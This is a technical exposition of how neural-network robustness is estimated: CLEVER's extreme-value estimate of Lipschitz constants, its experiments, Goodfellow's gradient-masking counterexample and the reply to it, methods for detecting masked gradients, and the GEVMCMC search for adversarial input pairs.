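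In high dimensions, the line joining a pair of points must also lie close to the gradient's direction for the slope to approach L. If h is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, and a single gradient gives L exactly. The slope between two points is L times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line joining them. In 784 dimensions, nearly all random directions are almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the largest of 1,024 slopes typically reaches 12% of L, and the largest of 512,000 reaches 17%. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) studies slopes between uniformly drawn points and derives a lower bound on the number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the dimension.

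Control engineers still use slope fits on systems whose state usually has far fewer coordinates than an image. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) recommends Wood and Zhang's procedure for estimating L from recorded transitions of a system. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) fits a separate reverse Weibull distribution for each control input. It infers the reverse Weibull type because the slopes are bounded, although a bounded quantity can also have a Gumbel limit. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) uses the upper end of a confidence interval for the endpoint, so that the estimate exceeds L with a chosen probability, provided that the fitted distribution is correct.

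### The guarantee and its proof

Weng and colleagues replaced slopes between pairs of points with gradient norms at single points, so the direction between points no longer matters. CLEVER stands for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, where "cross" refers to the difference between the scores of two classes.

The guarantee is the one stated earlier for margins, restricted to a ball around the image x₀. Let g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) be the margin of the assigned class c over another class j, and let L be the largest gradient norm of g in the ball of radius R around x₀. Then class j cannot overtake class c under any perturbation δ with

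‖δ‖ < min{ g(x₀)/L, R }.

The proof takes two steps. A perturbation no larger than R stays inside the ball, so the margin changes by at most L‖δ‖, and therefore

g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ is below g(x₀)/L, so class c still has the higher score. The cap at R is necessary because L bounds the gradients only inside the ball.

A single evaluation of the network gives g(x₀), but L is unknown. The CLEVER algorithm estimates it as follows:

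1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball of radius R = 5 around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of g at each point by backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating a network's derivatives, and keep the largest norm.
3. Repeat the first two steps until there are 500 batch maxima, which takes 512,000 gradients.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, G(y) = exp{−[(a − y)/b]^k} for y < a, to the batch maxima by maximum likelihood. The fitted endpoint a is the estimate of L.
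5. Report the score min{ g(x₀)/a, R }.

This gives a targeted score for an attacker who wants the label j. The untargeted score is the smallest targeted score over all classes other than c.

Suppose a network gives an image of a 3 the score 8.2 for the class "3" and 5.0 for the class "8", so the margin is 3.2. The 500 batch maxima have a median of 3.27 and a largest value of 3.85, and the fit returns an endpoint a = 4.0, with b = 0.8 and k = 4 (ξ = −1/4). The targeted score is 3.2/4.0 = 0.80. Using the largest observed norm instead of the fitted endpoint would give 0.83, so the extrapolation changes the result by 4% here. Suppose also that the class "5" has a score of 3.7, a margin of 4.5 and a fitted endpoint of 9.0. Its targeted score is 0.50, so the class with the second-highest network score is not always the easiest to reach. The untargeted score is also 0.50 if no other class has a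 lower targeted score.

The score is a guarantee only if a is at least as large as the true L. Maximum likelihood estimates L itself rather than an upper bound on it, so a will often be too low, and the score too high, even if the model is correct. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* adds a margin for this error, but CLEVER does not.

On a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, a batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, 5.0 for ResNet-50 and 8.9 for Inception-v3, all ImageNet classifiers. With 500 batches, one targeted score takes 24 to 74 minutes. An untargeted score over ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take about 17 days even for MobileNet if each class is handled separately, as the algorithm is written. Weng and colleagues computed untargeted scores only for MNIST and CIFAR, which have ten classes. They also found that 50 or 100 batches usually give nearly the same score as 500.

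### Eleven networks and two attacks

The experiments cover the three ImageNet classifiers and four networks each for MNIST and CIFAR. The four are a network with one hidden layer, a seven-layer convolutional network, and two defended versions of the convolutional network. One uses defensive distillation, which retrains the network on the class probabilities that the original network produced. The other replaces the ReLU with a bounded ReLU, whose output cannot exceed a fixed limit.

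Weng and colleagues used 500 test images for each small network and 100 for each ImageNet network, and skipped any that the network misclassified. Each image had three target classes: the least likely class, a random class and the runner-up. They ran two attacks on the same images. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a successful perturbation with a small ℓ2 norm. The iterative fast gradient sign method takes repeated steps along the sign of the gradient, much as PGD does. Both attacks succeeded on every image, so each gives an upper bound on the smallest harmful perturbation.

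If the CLEVER score were a valid lower bound for every image, its average could not exceed the average distortion of a successful attack on the same images. The table lists the average CLEVER score followed by the average Carlini–Wagner distortion, both in the ℓ2 norm. Bold marks the cases where the score is higher.

| Network | Least likely class | Random class | Runner-up class |
|---|---|---|---|
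| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.409 / 2.575 | 1.432 / 1.833 | **1.383 / 1.128** |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.257 / 2.377 | 1.227 / 2.005 | 0.987 / 1.504 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.532 / 2.644 | 1.340 / 2.240 | 1.330 / 1.542 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | **3.312 / 2.349** | **2.565 / 1.923** | **1.583 / 1.404** |
| CIFAR, one hidden layer | 0.620 / 1.123 | 0.597 / 0.673 | **0.599 / 0.262** |
| CIFAR, convolutional | 0.156 / 0.836 | 0.146 / 0.372 | 0.123 / 0.188 |
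| CIFAR, distilled | 0.347 / 2.065 | 0.307 / 0.624 | 0.220 / 0.296 |
| CIFAR, bounded ReLU | 0.140 / 0.407 | 0.103 / 0.303 | 0.052 / 0.152 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.524 / 0.628 | 0.466 / 0.595 | 0.234 / 0.287 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.357 / 0.767 | 0.299 / 0.647 | 0.134 / 0.212 |
| MobileNet | 0.617 / 0.837 | 0.439 / 0.603 | 0.144 / 0.190 |

In five of the 33 cases the average score exceeds the average distortion, so for at least some of those images the score is not a lower bound. The relative excess is largest on the CIFAR network with one hidden layer, where the average score for the runner-up class is more than twice the average distortion. On the two networks with one hidden layer, the score barely depends on the target, although the attack needs less than half as much distortion for the runner-up as for the least likely class. In the ℓ∞ norm, the average score exceeds the average distortion in one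 further case, again for the runner-up class on that CIFAR network, where the average score is 0.014 and the average distortion for the gradient-sign attack is 0.013. The average untargeted scores are below the average distortions of both attacks for all eight small networks.

Averages can hide failures on individual images. Weng and colleagues also counted the images whose ℓ2 score exceeded the Carlini–Wagner distortion for the three ImageNet networks. The share for Inception-v3 was 25% with the least likely class as the target, 23% with a random class and 15% with the runner-up. It was at most 4% for ResNet-50 and MobileNet. They note that the excess was usually small. The comparison is inconclusive for the remaining images, because a better attack might need less distortion than the score.

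In the ℓ∞ norm, no ImageNet score exceeded an attack's distortion, but the scores were much lower than the distortions. On ResNet-50 with the least likely target, the average score was 0.002, while the gradient-sign attack needed a distortion of 0.015. A gap this large means either that the network is far more fragile than the attacks showed or that the bound is far too cautious.

Weng and colleagues interpret a small gap between the score and the attack's distortion as a sign that the attack is nearly optimal. But underestimating L raises the score, while the guarantee lowers it by assuming that the margin falls at the steepest possible rate all the way from the image to the class boundary, which real margins rarely do. A small gap can therefore also result from these two errors cancelling out.

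CLEVER scores also rank networks with mixed success. Of the three ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 required the most distortion to attack with random targets but had the lowest CLEVER score. On CIFAR, the bounded ReLU made the network less robust by both the score and the attack. On MNIST, it raised the average score for the least likely class from 1.26 to 3.31, which Weng and colleagues took as evidence that the defence works, but the attack needed slightly less distortion than on the undefended network for all three targets. The score and the attack probably differ because a unit at its upper limit has zero gradient, so gradients at randomly drawn points are smaller than those an attacker would meet. The next section covers this effect, called gradient masking, and a later extension of CLEVER that uses second derivatives.

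Slopes between pairs did much worse. When Weng and colleagues applied Wood and Zhang's procedure to the eight small networks, the average scores exceeded the distortions of both attacks for every network and target, in both norms. For the MNIST network with one hidden layer and the least likely class, the average ℓ2 score was 8.0 with the slope method and 1.4 with CLEVER, while the attack's average distortion was 2.6. The slope score is 5.7 times the CLEVER score, close to the factor of about six expected from the linear example if the largest of 512,000 slopes reaches 17% of L.

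### How well the fit supports the endpoint

Weng and colleagues checked the reverse Weibull fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which rejects a fit if the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions is too wide. On ten of the eleven networks, at least 98% of images had fits that the test did not reject at the 5% level. On the MNIST network with the bounded ReLU, the share was between 93.3% and 98.2%, depending on the norm and the target.

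These percentages are weaker evidence for the reverse Weibull model than they seem. The standard test assumes that the parameters were chosen before anyone saw the data, but these parameters were fitted to the same 500 maxima used in the test. This pulls the fitted curve toward the observed one and makes rejections too rare. Even if the model were exactly right, a correctly calibrated test at the 5% level would reject about 25 of 500 images, yet this test rejected none on the MNIST network with one hidden layer, for any norm or target. A tester can calibrate the test by drawing artificial samples from the fitted distribution, refitting the model to each one and recording the gap between each sample's curve and its refitted curve.

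Even a calibrated test would provide little information about the endpoint. With 500 maxima and fixed parameters, the standard test accepts gaps of up to 0.061 between the empirical and fitted cumulative distributions. In the worked example, changing ξ from −0.25 to −0.15 while keeping the GEV location at 3.2 and the scale at 0.2 shifts the cumulative distribution by at most 0.028, so the test will usually accept both fits. But the endpoint rises from 4.0 to 4.53, and the score falls from 0.80 to 0.71. The difference between the endpoints lies in the upper tail, beyond most of the data.

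**Piecewise-constant gradients.** As noted earlier, the limit theorem does not strictly apply to the gradient norm of a ReLU network. The network is linear on each of finitely many regions, so the norm's cumulative distribution is a staircase. Weng and colleagues prove in an appendix that a network with U hidden ReLU units in one layer and d inputs has at most

C(U, 0) + C(U, 1) + … + C(U, d)

such regions, where C(U, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the U units. With two inputs and three units the limit is seven.

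How much this matters depends on the share p of the ball that the steepest region fills. If p is 1%, practically every batch of 1,024 points hits the region, so all the maxima equal L and no fit is needed. If p is one in 10,000, about 49 of the 500 batches return exactly L. A continuous distribution does not allow such ties, but its fitted endpoint must lie above the largest observation, so the estimate does not fall below L. If p is one in a billion, all 512,000 draws together have a 0.05% chance of hitting the region. If they all miss it, the fit depends entirely on smaller gradient norms from other regions, and no theorem connects those to L.

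The good fits are still possible because the formula allows up to 2^100, or about 10^30, regions for 100 hidden units and 784 inputs, and a step function with that many steps can look smooth wherever the samples fall. Extreme value theory can then describe the sampled range well without being valid at the very top. Piecewise-constant gradients cannot explain all the excessive scores, because the two networks with one hidden layer use softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, and their average scores for the runner-up class also exceed the attack's distortion.

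The true L never decreases as the radius R grows, since a larger ball contains all the gradients of a smaller one. A ball much larger than the perturbations of interest can therefore make the true bound more conservative than necessary. In the worked example, suppose the steepest gradient within a radius of 1 is only 2.5. The bound is then min{3.2/2.5, 1} = 1, compared with 0.80 for the ball of radius 5. On the ImageNet networks, the average Carlini–Wagner distortion was between 0.19 and 0.84, so the radius of 5 was 6 to 26 times as large.

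A radius of 5 is even harder to justify in the ℓ∞ norm. Weng and colleagues give 1 as the largest possible ℓ∞ distortion of an image, so pixel values span a range of 1. A uniform draw from an ℓ∞ ball of radius 5 has only a 10% chance of placing any given pixel in that range. The algorithm as published does not clip pixel values to this range, so practically none of the points it samples are valid images.

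But a larger ball does not necessarily make the *estimated* score more cautious, because it also moves the samples outward. As with the unit ball earlier, nearly all draws land close to the surface. With 784 pixels and R = 5, the nearest of 512,000 random points is typically 4.91 from the image in the ℓ2 norm. On the MNIST convolutional network the attack succeeded at average distances between 1.5 and 2.4, so the algorithm samples no gradients from the region where the label changes. If the network is steeper near the image than in this outer shell, the estimate of L will be too low and the score too high. A tester who wants to know about perturbations of size 2 would do better to sample balls of several smaller radii and compare the scores.

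### Sampling estimators since CLEVER

Luo and colleagues, in their 2026 review, describe extreme-value methods such as CLEVER as scalable and often tight in practice, but without formal certificates. Methods that compute a proven bound from the weights, covered in a later section, give stronger guarantees but need much more computation. The theorem gives g(x₀)/L as a lower bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation, although Luo and colleagues summarize it as an upper bound on adversarial perturbations.

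Some newer estimators omit the extrapolation. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest sampled gradient norm as its estimate and focuses on sampling better points. This estimate is always a lower bound on L, so it cannot serve as a certificate.

Their method divides the input domain into subregions and gives each one a score:

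s_max + c · √( ln(t + 1) / n ) · s_σ.

Here s_max is the largest gradient norm found in the subregion so far, n the number of draws it has received, t the number of draws overall, s_σ a measure of how much the norms vary there, and c a constant that the tester chooses. The next draw comes from the subregion with the highest score. A subregion can score high because steep gradients have already been found there, or because its gradients vary and it has received few draws. The method halves the highest-scoring subregion across its longest side at exponentially spaced times. A new subregion receives the next draws until it has more than ten, so that its score is based on some data.

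Nazarov and colleagues tested the method on small ReLU networks that distinguish a handwritten 1 from a 7, and compared the results with exact values from an integer-programming solver. On a network with one hidden layer of 8 units, 5,000 draws came within 0.007% of the exact constant, whether or not the draws were steered. With two hidden layers of 8 units, 10,000 draws came within 0.3%. With two hidden layers of 20 units, the exact constant was 349.7. The largest norm in 150,000 uniform draws was 277.2, which is 20.7% too low, and steering raised it to 290.1, which is 17.0% too low. These figures are the best of five runs. Dividing a margin by the two norms would give scores that are 26% and 21% too high.

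The exact solver took 6 seconds on that network, while uniform sampling took 12 seconds and steered sampling took 45. For a network of this size, sampling was slower and less accurate than the solver. Sampling is useful for networks too large for the solver, but its error on them is unknown.

Steering probably helped so little because the domain has so many dimensions. In their other experiments, Nazarov and colleagues doubled the number of draws between cuts. On that schedule, 150,000 draws allow 17 cuts, which can divide the domain along at most 17 of the 784 pixels. Along the rest, each subregion is as wide as the whole domain. On four of the five networks, steered and uniform sampling returned the same largest norm to within 0.00001. Such agreement would be very unlikely if gradient norms had a continuous distribution, but it is unsurprising for ReLU networks, where the gradient is constant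 within each linear region and both methods can sample the same region.

For the deepest network, with five hidden layers of 8 units, the solver ran out of time. The largest sampled norm was 94, and the best proven upper bound from another method was 429. Nazarov and colleagues attribute the gap to a loose upper bound. That may be right, but the sampled value could also be far too low, as it was for the network with two layers of 20 units. The true constant could lie anywhere between 94 and 429.

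## A staircase function that hides the gradient from CLEVER

The guarantee behind the CLEVER score depends on the steepest gradient in a ball around the image, but the algorithm computes gradients only at randomly drawn points. A few months after CLEVER was published, Goodfellow (2018) showed in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that these samples can badly underestimate the steepest gradient. The counterexample is a classifier that is easy to fool even though its gradient is zero at practically every point.

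### Jumps

Goodfellow takes a network g that is sensitive to its input, as undefended networks usually are, and puts a staircase function in front of it:

f(x) = g(h(x)), with h(x) = ceil(cx)/c.

Here "ceil" rounds up to the next whole number, so h rounds every input up to a multiple of 1/c. With c = 255, h leaves 8-bit images unchanged, because their pixel values are already multiples of 1/255. On these images f and g give identical outputs, so any 8-bit adversarial example that fools g also fools f.

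The staircase h is flat between its jumps, so the gradient of f is zero there even where the gradient of g is not, and a random sample lands exactly on a jump with probability zero. For example, with a single input coordinate, an image at x = 0 and the margin 3.2 − 4x, every gradient sampled without the staircase has norm 4. The score is then 3.2/4 = 0.80, and the label does change just beyond x = 0.80. With the staircase, the label changes at the same place, since 0.80 is 204/255, but all 512,000 sampled norms are zero. The estimate of the Lipschitz constant L is therefore zero, and the ratio of margin to L is infinite. The algorithm caps the score at the sampling radius, so it returns 5, the highest score possible.

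### Ramps

CLEVER's theorem covers only Lipschitz functions, and a function with jumps is not one. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump by a short linear ramp. Let r be the share of each step that the ramp occupies. The ramp has slope 1/r, so the margin in the example has the Lipschitz constant L = 4/r, which is finite. A uniform draw misses the ramps with probability 1 − r, and n independent draws all miss them with probability

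(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn) for small r.

(Goodfellow gives the chance for one draw as 1 − δ, where δ is the ramp width. This is correct if δ is a fraction of the step.) The table applies the formula to one batch and to a full CLEVER run. Its last column is the bound 3.2/L that the theorem gives with the true constant.

| Ramp share r | True L | Chance that 1,024 draws miss | Chance that 512,000 draws miss | Bound from true L |
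|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 20 | 10^−99 | practically 0 | 0.16 |
| 10^−3 | 4,000 | 0.36 | 10^−222 | 0.0008 |
| 10^−5 | 400,000 | 0.990 | 0.006 | 0.000008 |
| 10^−6 | 4 million | 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.0000008 |
| 10^−7 | 40 million | 0.9999 | 0.95 | 0.00000008 |

Goodfellow's illustration uses r = 1/5, which is easy to draw but too large to hide the gradient from CLEVER. The first batch would include points on the ramps, and the score would be at most 0.16. That is a valid though pessimistic bound, since the label changes at 0.80 whatever the value of r. At r = 10^−7, 19 out of 20 full runs miss every ramp and return 5. At r = 10^−6, about 60% of runs return 5, and in the others at least one draw has a gradient norm of 4 million, which pushes the score below one millionth.

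Taking more draws does not solve the problem, because making the ramps ten times narrower cancels the benefit of ten times as many draws. If each of 784 pixels passes through its own staircase, the gradient at a draw is zero only when all 784 pixel values miss the ramps, so the ramps must be 784 times narrower to hide the gradient equally well. The draws missed the cone hidden in the unit ball because nearly all of them were far from it, but they miss the ramps even though each coordinate of every draw lies within 1/255 of one.

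### Rounding and saturated units

Goodfellow also argues that no program can meet the theorem's conditions. A computer rounds numbers to a fixed number of bits, so any function it evaluates is either constant or changes in jumps, and a function with jumps is not Lipschitz. For example, a ramp with r = 10^−7 is only 4 × 10^−10 wide, but neighbouring 32-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 6 × 10^−8 apart, so the program would execute the ramp as a jump.

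This objection is too strong in general. A computer can represent only finitely many inputs, so the ratio of output change to input change always has a largest value. Backpropagation also uses the formulas for derivatives rather than comparing rounded outputs, so for the function 4x it returns 4 however coarse the rounding is.

The problem occurs in practice with saturated units, whose output has almost reached its limit. The sigmoid σ(z) has slope σ(1 − σ). At z = 18, 32-bit arithmetic rounds σ to 1, so the computed slope is exactly zero. In a network, a sharp sigmoid such as σ(1000x) acts much like one step of the staircase. It climbs from almost 0 to almost 1 between x = −0.005 and x = 0.005, and its computed slope is zero from x = 0.018 onward.

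*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports vanishing gradients of this kind in undefended networks that distinguish filled from blank bubbles on ballots. For one image, the two raw scores were 49.2 and −48.6. The softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities, rounded the second probability to zero, and the gradient of the usual training loss vanished too. One of the networks stayed 100% accurate under an attack that used this loss, even when the attack could change every pixel by any amount. With a loss computed from the raw scores, the same attack reduced the accuracy to zero.

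Goodfellow's last objection is that CLEVER gives no warning when it fails this way, so a user who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the gradients are useless.

### Treating the staircase as the identity

Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, replied later in 2018 in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They describe CLEVER as a tool for designers who can see every layer of the network. They add that it always uses the raw scores, so a saturated softmax does not affect it, and that its many random draws are likely to reach beyond any small region of masked gradients around the image.

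The results for defensive distillation support the point about raw scores. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) report in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that a distilled MNIST network kept 95% accuracy when the attack went through the softmax, but only 1% when it used the raw scores. In the original CLEVER experiments, distillation raised the CLEVER scores on MNIST only moderately. But using raw scores does not help when units inside the network saturate, as in Goodfellow's example. Such saturation probably explains the bounded ReLU's high CLEVER scores on MNIST.

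For layers such as the staircase, the reply adopts a method from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, who found masked gradients in seven of nine defences at one machine-learning conference. The method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, runs the network forward as it is. On the way back, it replaces the troublesome layer with a smooth approximation. If h(x) is close to x, the identity function will do, and the gradient becomes

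∇f(x) ≈ ∇g evaluated at h(x).

In the one-coordinate example, this restores the gradient norm to 4 at every draw and the score to 0.80. Goodfellow had already conceded that a user who knows about the staircase can remove it, so both sides agree on this case.

Weng and colleagues tested the method on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer ImageNet classifier. They used 100 images, skipped any that the network misclassified, and drew 200 batches of 1,024 points. One transformation cut each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression at 75% quality. The table gives average ℓ2 scores, with the average distortion of the Carlini–Wagner attack for comparison.

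| Target class | No transformation | 3-bit colour | JPEG | Attack distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

Weng and colleagues conclude that the transformations do not make the network itself more robust. The scores support this, since none rose and those for the runner-up class fell by 28% and 19%. With the repair, CLEVER no longer gives the absurd score of 5.

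The repaired score is still not a bound for the network with the transformation in place. Cutting a channel to 3 bits rounds it down to a multiple of 32, so changing a pixel from 96 to 95 changes the rounded value from 96 to 64. A perturbation confined to pixels on such thresholds can grow 32-fold, so one with ℓ2 size 0.1, below the score of 0.102, could have size 3.2 when it reaches the network. This amplification does not occur with 255 steps and 8-bit images, which is why the repair works so well on Goodfellow's staircase.

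Such errors matter less for an attack than for a bound. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the substituted gradients are slightly wrong and that the attack may therefore need more steps. But if it finds an adversarial example, anyone can check it on the unmodified network. Pintor and colleagues used the method against a defence that included JPEG compression, and accuracy fell from 74% to 1%. CLEVER uses the size of the gradient in a formula, and there is no comparable way to check whether that size is too small.

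The identity is also a poor substitute for a layer that changes its input substantially. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) identifies h(x) ≈ x as the method's key assumption and proposes defences designed to violate it.

The reply also introduces a second-order score for twice-differentiable networks, which combines the gradient at the image with a sampled estimate of the largest curvature in the ball. On a CIFAR network, this score averaged 0.026 for the runner-up class and 0.051 for the least likely class, close to the original score's 0.024 and 0.057. All of these averages were below the attack's distortion. The second-order score has the same weakness as the original, because a smoothed staircase has almost no curvature outside its ramps.

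### Masking without a masking layer

The reply concludes that these results remedy Goodfellow's concerns, but they do so only for masking layers that the designer knows about and can approximate. They don't show that an unfamiliar network has no narrow steep regions, and seeing all its weights is not enough to find them. Goodfellow's summary, "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", therefore still holds. Descriptions of CLEVER often fail to distinguish the two. For example, the documentation of a software library, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), calls the score an estimate but also describes it as constructed so that no perturbation smaller than the score produces the target class.

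Training alone can also mask gradients, even in a network with no staircase function that a designer could replace. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied a popular method that trains a network to give similar outputs for clean and perturbed images. With one common group of settings, seven of ten CIFAR-100 runs that differed only in random seed showed signs of masked gradients. One of the seven networks had 28.7% accuracy under PGD but 12.2% under an attack that uses no gradients.

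It is unclear how CLEVER would score such a network, because masked gradients are not always small. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) compared CIFAR-10 networks and found that several with masked gradients had unusually large gradients at the test images, and that these gradients pointed in unhelpful directions. Large gradients would lower a CLEVER score, but the score becomes too high when gradients are small at the sampled points and large somewhere between them.

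### Detecting masked gradients

This difference determines which detection methods are useful for CLEVER. Gomes's two best measures compare directions. One is the cosine between the perturbation from a single gradient step and the one from PGD, and the other is the similarity between successive PGD perturbations. A network trained against PGD had a cosine of 0.72, and one with masked gradients had 0.07. But an ordinary undefended network had 0.06, so a low value alone does not indicate masking. On the pure staircase the gradient is zero, so it has no direction to compare.

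A simpler check is whether the gradients are zero. One of the six indicators that Pintor and colleagues propose flags a problem if any of a small sample of inputs has a gradient of zero. This would detect the staircase, as would inspecting the 512,000 sampled gradient norms, which are all zero, but neither check would detect a blend of the staircase and the identity, (x + h(x))/2. In the one-coordinate example, this blend gives a gradient norm of 2 at every sampled point and a score of 1.6, while the label still changes at 0.80.

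Comparing gradients with actual output changes would expose the blend if the steps were large enough. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, makes this comparison with steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 in ten random directions per image. On the blend, a step of 0.01 to either side spans about five stairs and gives an average slope near 4, twice the computed gradient. A step of 0.0001 would usually stay on one stair and agree with the gradient. The check also covers only the neighbourhoods of the points tested.

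In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test robustness evaluations by giving a network a known weakness and checking whether the evaluation finds it. They retrain only the network's last layer, so that it separates chosen points on the surface of a ball around an image from points well inside the ball. Each chosen point is then an adversarial example at a known distance ε. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test.

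The same construction could test CLEVER. A score above ε on the modified network would prove that the estimate is too high, and a staircase in the retained layers would produce such a score whenever ε is below the sampling radius. A score below ε would be weaker evidence, because the new last layer has different margins and gradients from the original. Pintor and colleagues similarly warn that a stronger attack may still succeed when none of their indicators is triggered.

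## GEVMCMC: a random search for nearby inputs with different outputs

CLEVER keeps one image fixed and uses sampled gradients to estimate the distance to the nearest harmful change. Hu and colleagues vary both images in a pair and compare the network's outputs on them directly. Their main method, GEVMCMC, is a Markov chain Monte Carlo walk through pairs of inputs that uses a fitted GEV distribution to help determine whether to move to a new pair.

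### Pairs that travel

A global adversarial pair consists of two inputs x₁ and x₂ in Ω, at most ε apart, that the network labels differently. Hu and colleagues search for such pairs by maximizing the loss D(f(x₁), f(x₂)) introduced earlier. For a regression network, they count a pair as adversarial if its loss is sufficiently large.

When GEVMCMC moves x₁, it treats the network's label for x₂ as the correct answer. The paper does not name the loss, so the calculations below assume the usual one for this purpose, the cross-entropy −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to x₂'s label for the input x₁. If the two labels differ, p is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least 0.69. The experiments use eleven classes, so any loss above ln 11 = 2.40 guarantees different labels, because a class with a probability below 1/11 can't be the most probable one.

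Their simpler method, global PGD or G-PGD, alternates between the two images:

1. Add random noise of up to ε per pixel to x₁ and clip the result to within ε of x₂.
2. Take 30 PGD steps of size ε/10 that raise the loss of x₁ against the label of x₂, and clip after each step.
3. Do the same to x₂, with x₁ fixed in its new position.
4. Record the pair and start the next round.

Two variants are cheaper. G-IFGSM leaves out the noise, and G-FGSM also replaces the 30 steps with a single step of size ε.

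A one-feature classifier from *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows how a pair of inputs moves. The classifier, trained on five points, predicts class 1 if 0.932x − 0.647 is at least zero and class 0 otherwise, so its boundary is at x = 0.6946. Let ε = 0.1 and start both inputs at 0.3, where the label is 0. In the first round, x₁ moves away from class 0 until it reaches the limit at 0.4, and x₂ then moves to 0.5. In the second round, x₁ moves to 0.6 and x₂ to 0.7, which has label 1. The pair then stays there, because the search now pushes x₁ away from class 1 and x₂ away from class 0, and the two are already ε apart.

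Each image can move by up to 2ε per pixel in a round, whereas a local attack stays within ε of its starting image. At ε = 0.1, a pixel can go from black to white in five rounds. The alternating search still reaches only a nearby local maximum of the loss, and Hu and colleagues developed GEVMCMC to escape such maxima.

### One round of GEVMCMC

GEVMCMC starts with a warm-up of G-PGD rounds, 10 for MNIST and 30 for CIFAR, which supplies some pairs with large losses. Each later round has five steps:

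1. Draw 59 pairs independently from a proposal distribution around the current pair.
2. Compute their losses and keep the pair with the highest loss as the candidate.
3. Fit a GEV distribution by maximum likelihood to the k largest losses found so far, including those of the current block.
4. Accept the candidate w in place of the current pair v with probability min{ 1, [p(D(w)) q(v | w)] / [p(D(v)) q(w | v)] }, where p is the fitted GEV density and q the proposal density.
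5. Record the current pair, which is w after an acceptance and v after a rejection.

Hu and colleagues don't explain why they use the number 59 or give a value for k. By the 59-run rule, the best pair in a block has a 95% chance of being in the top 5% of proposals from the current pair, but this doesn't show how it compares with pairs elsewhere in Ω.

The proposal distribution describes a pair by its centre c and a difference vector Δ, with x₁ = c + Δ and x₂ = c − Δ. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to c, scaled to length 1. The new centre comes from a Gaussian distribution around the old one with covariance

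λ₀² I + (λ_m² − λ₀²) g gᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. The standard deviation is therefore λ_m along the gradient and λ₀ in every direction perpendicular to it. For MNIST these are 0.12 and 0.03, and for CIFAR 0.024 and 0.003. Each entry of the new Δ is ε/2 times the sign of the matching entry of g with probability p_B, and the opposite value otherwise. With p_B = 0.95 for MNIST, about 39 of the 784 pixels go against the gradient. With p_B = 0.99 for CIFAR, about 31 of 3,072 do.

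The two images of a proposed pair thus differ by exactly ε in every pixel with a nonzero gradient. This is a sensible choice, since the largest output changes often occur at the limit of the permitted distance. Stretching the Gaussian along the gradient has only a small effect. On MNIST the centre also moves in 783 perpendicular directions. A typical step has length 0.85, and its component along the gradient accounts for only 2% of the squared length. That component is also as likely to point downhill as uphill. The centre drifts uphill because the search chooses the best of 59 pairs, and the largest of 59 moves along the gradient is typically about 0.28.

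The method also uses the gradient with respect to c to update Δ, which is correct only for some losses. If x₂ enters the loss only through its label, a small shift of c and an equal change of Δ have the same effect on the loss, because both move x₁ equally and leave the label of x₂ unchanged. For a regression network with a squared-difference loss, the two gradients differ. If f(x) = 3x, the loss is (6Δ)² = 36Δ², which does not depend on c, so the gradient with respect to c is zero even though a larger Δ would raise the loss. A tester of a regression network should therefore choose Δ using the gradient with respect to Δ.

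### What the walk samples

Hu and colleagues' claim that the walk's sampling distribution converges to the GEV distribution would be false even for a standard Metropolis–Hastings walk with a fixed density p and correct proposal terms. Such a walk visits each pair in proportion to p(D), so the density of its losses at l is proportional to p(l) times the number of pairs with a loss near l. The losses would follow the GEV distribution only if every loss level were equally common among the pairs.

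For example, suppose p is a Gumbel density with location 10 and scale 2, and the number of pairs with loss l is proportional to e^(−l). The Gumbel distribution has a mean of 11.2, and 12.7% of its probability lies above 14. The walk's losses have a mean of 8.2, and only 0.04% of them exceed 14. In an image space with hundreds of dimensions, large losses are probably even rarer than in this example.

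The GEV density is also an odd target for a search because it declines beyond its peak. With the same Gumbel fit, the density is 0.184 at a loss of 10, which is the peak, and 0.059 at 14. If the proposal terms are equal, the walk accepts a move from 10 to 14 with probability 0.059/0.184, or about 32%, but always accepts the move back. Below the peak, the walk favours larger losses. It always accepts a move from 6 to 10, and accepts the move back with probability 1.2%. The rule therefore moves the walk toward losses near the peak and makes it less likely to accept larger ones. A density proportional to exp(D/T) would always favour the larger loss.

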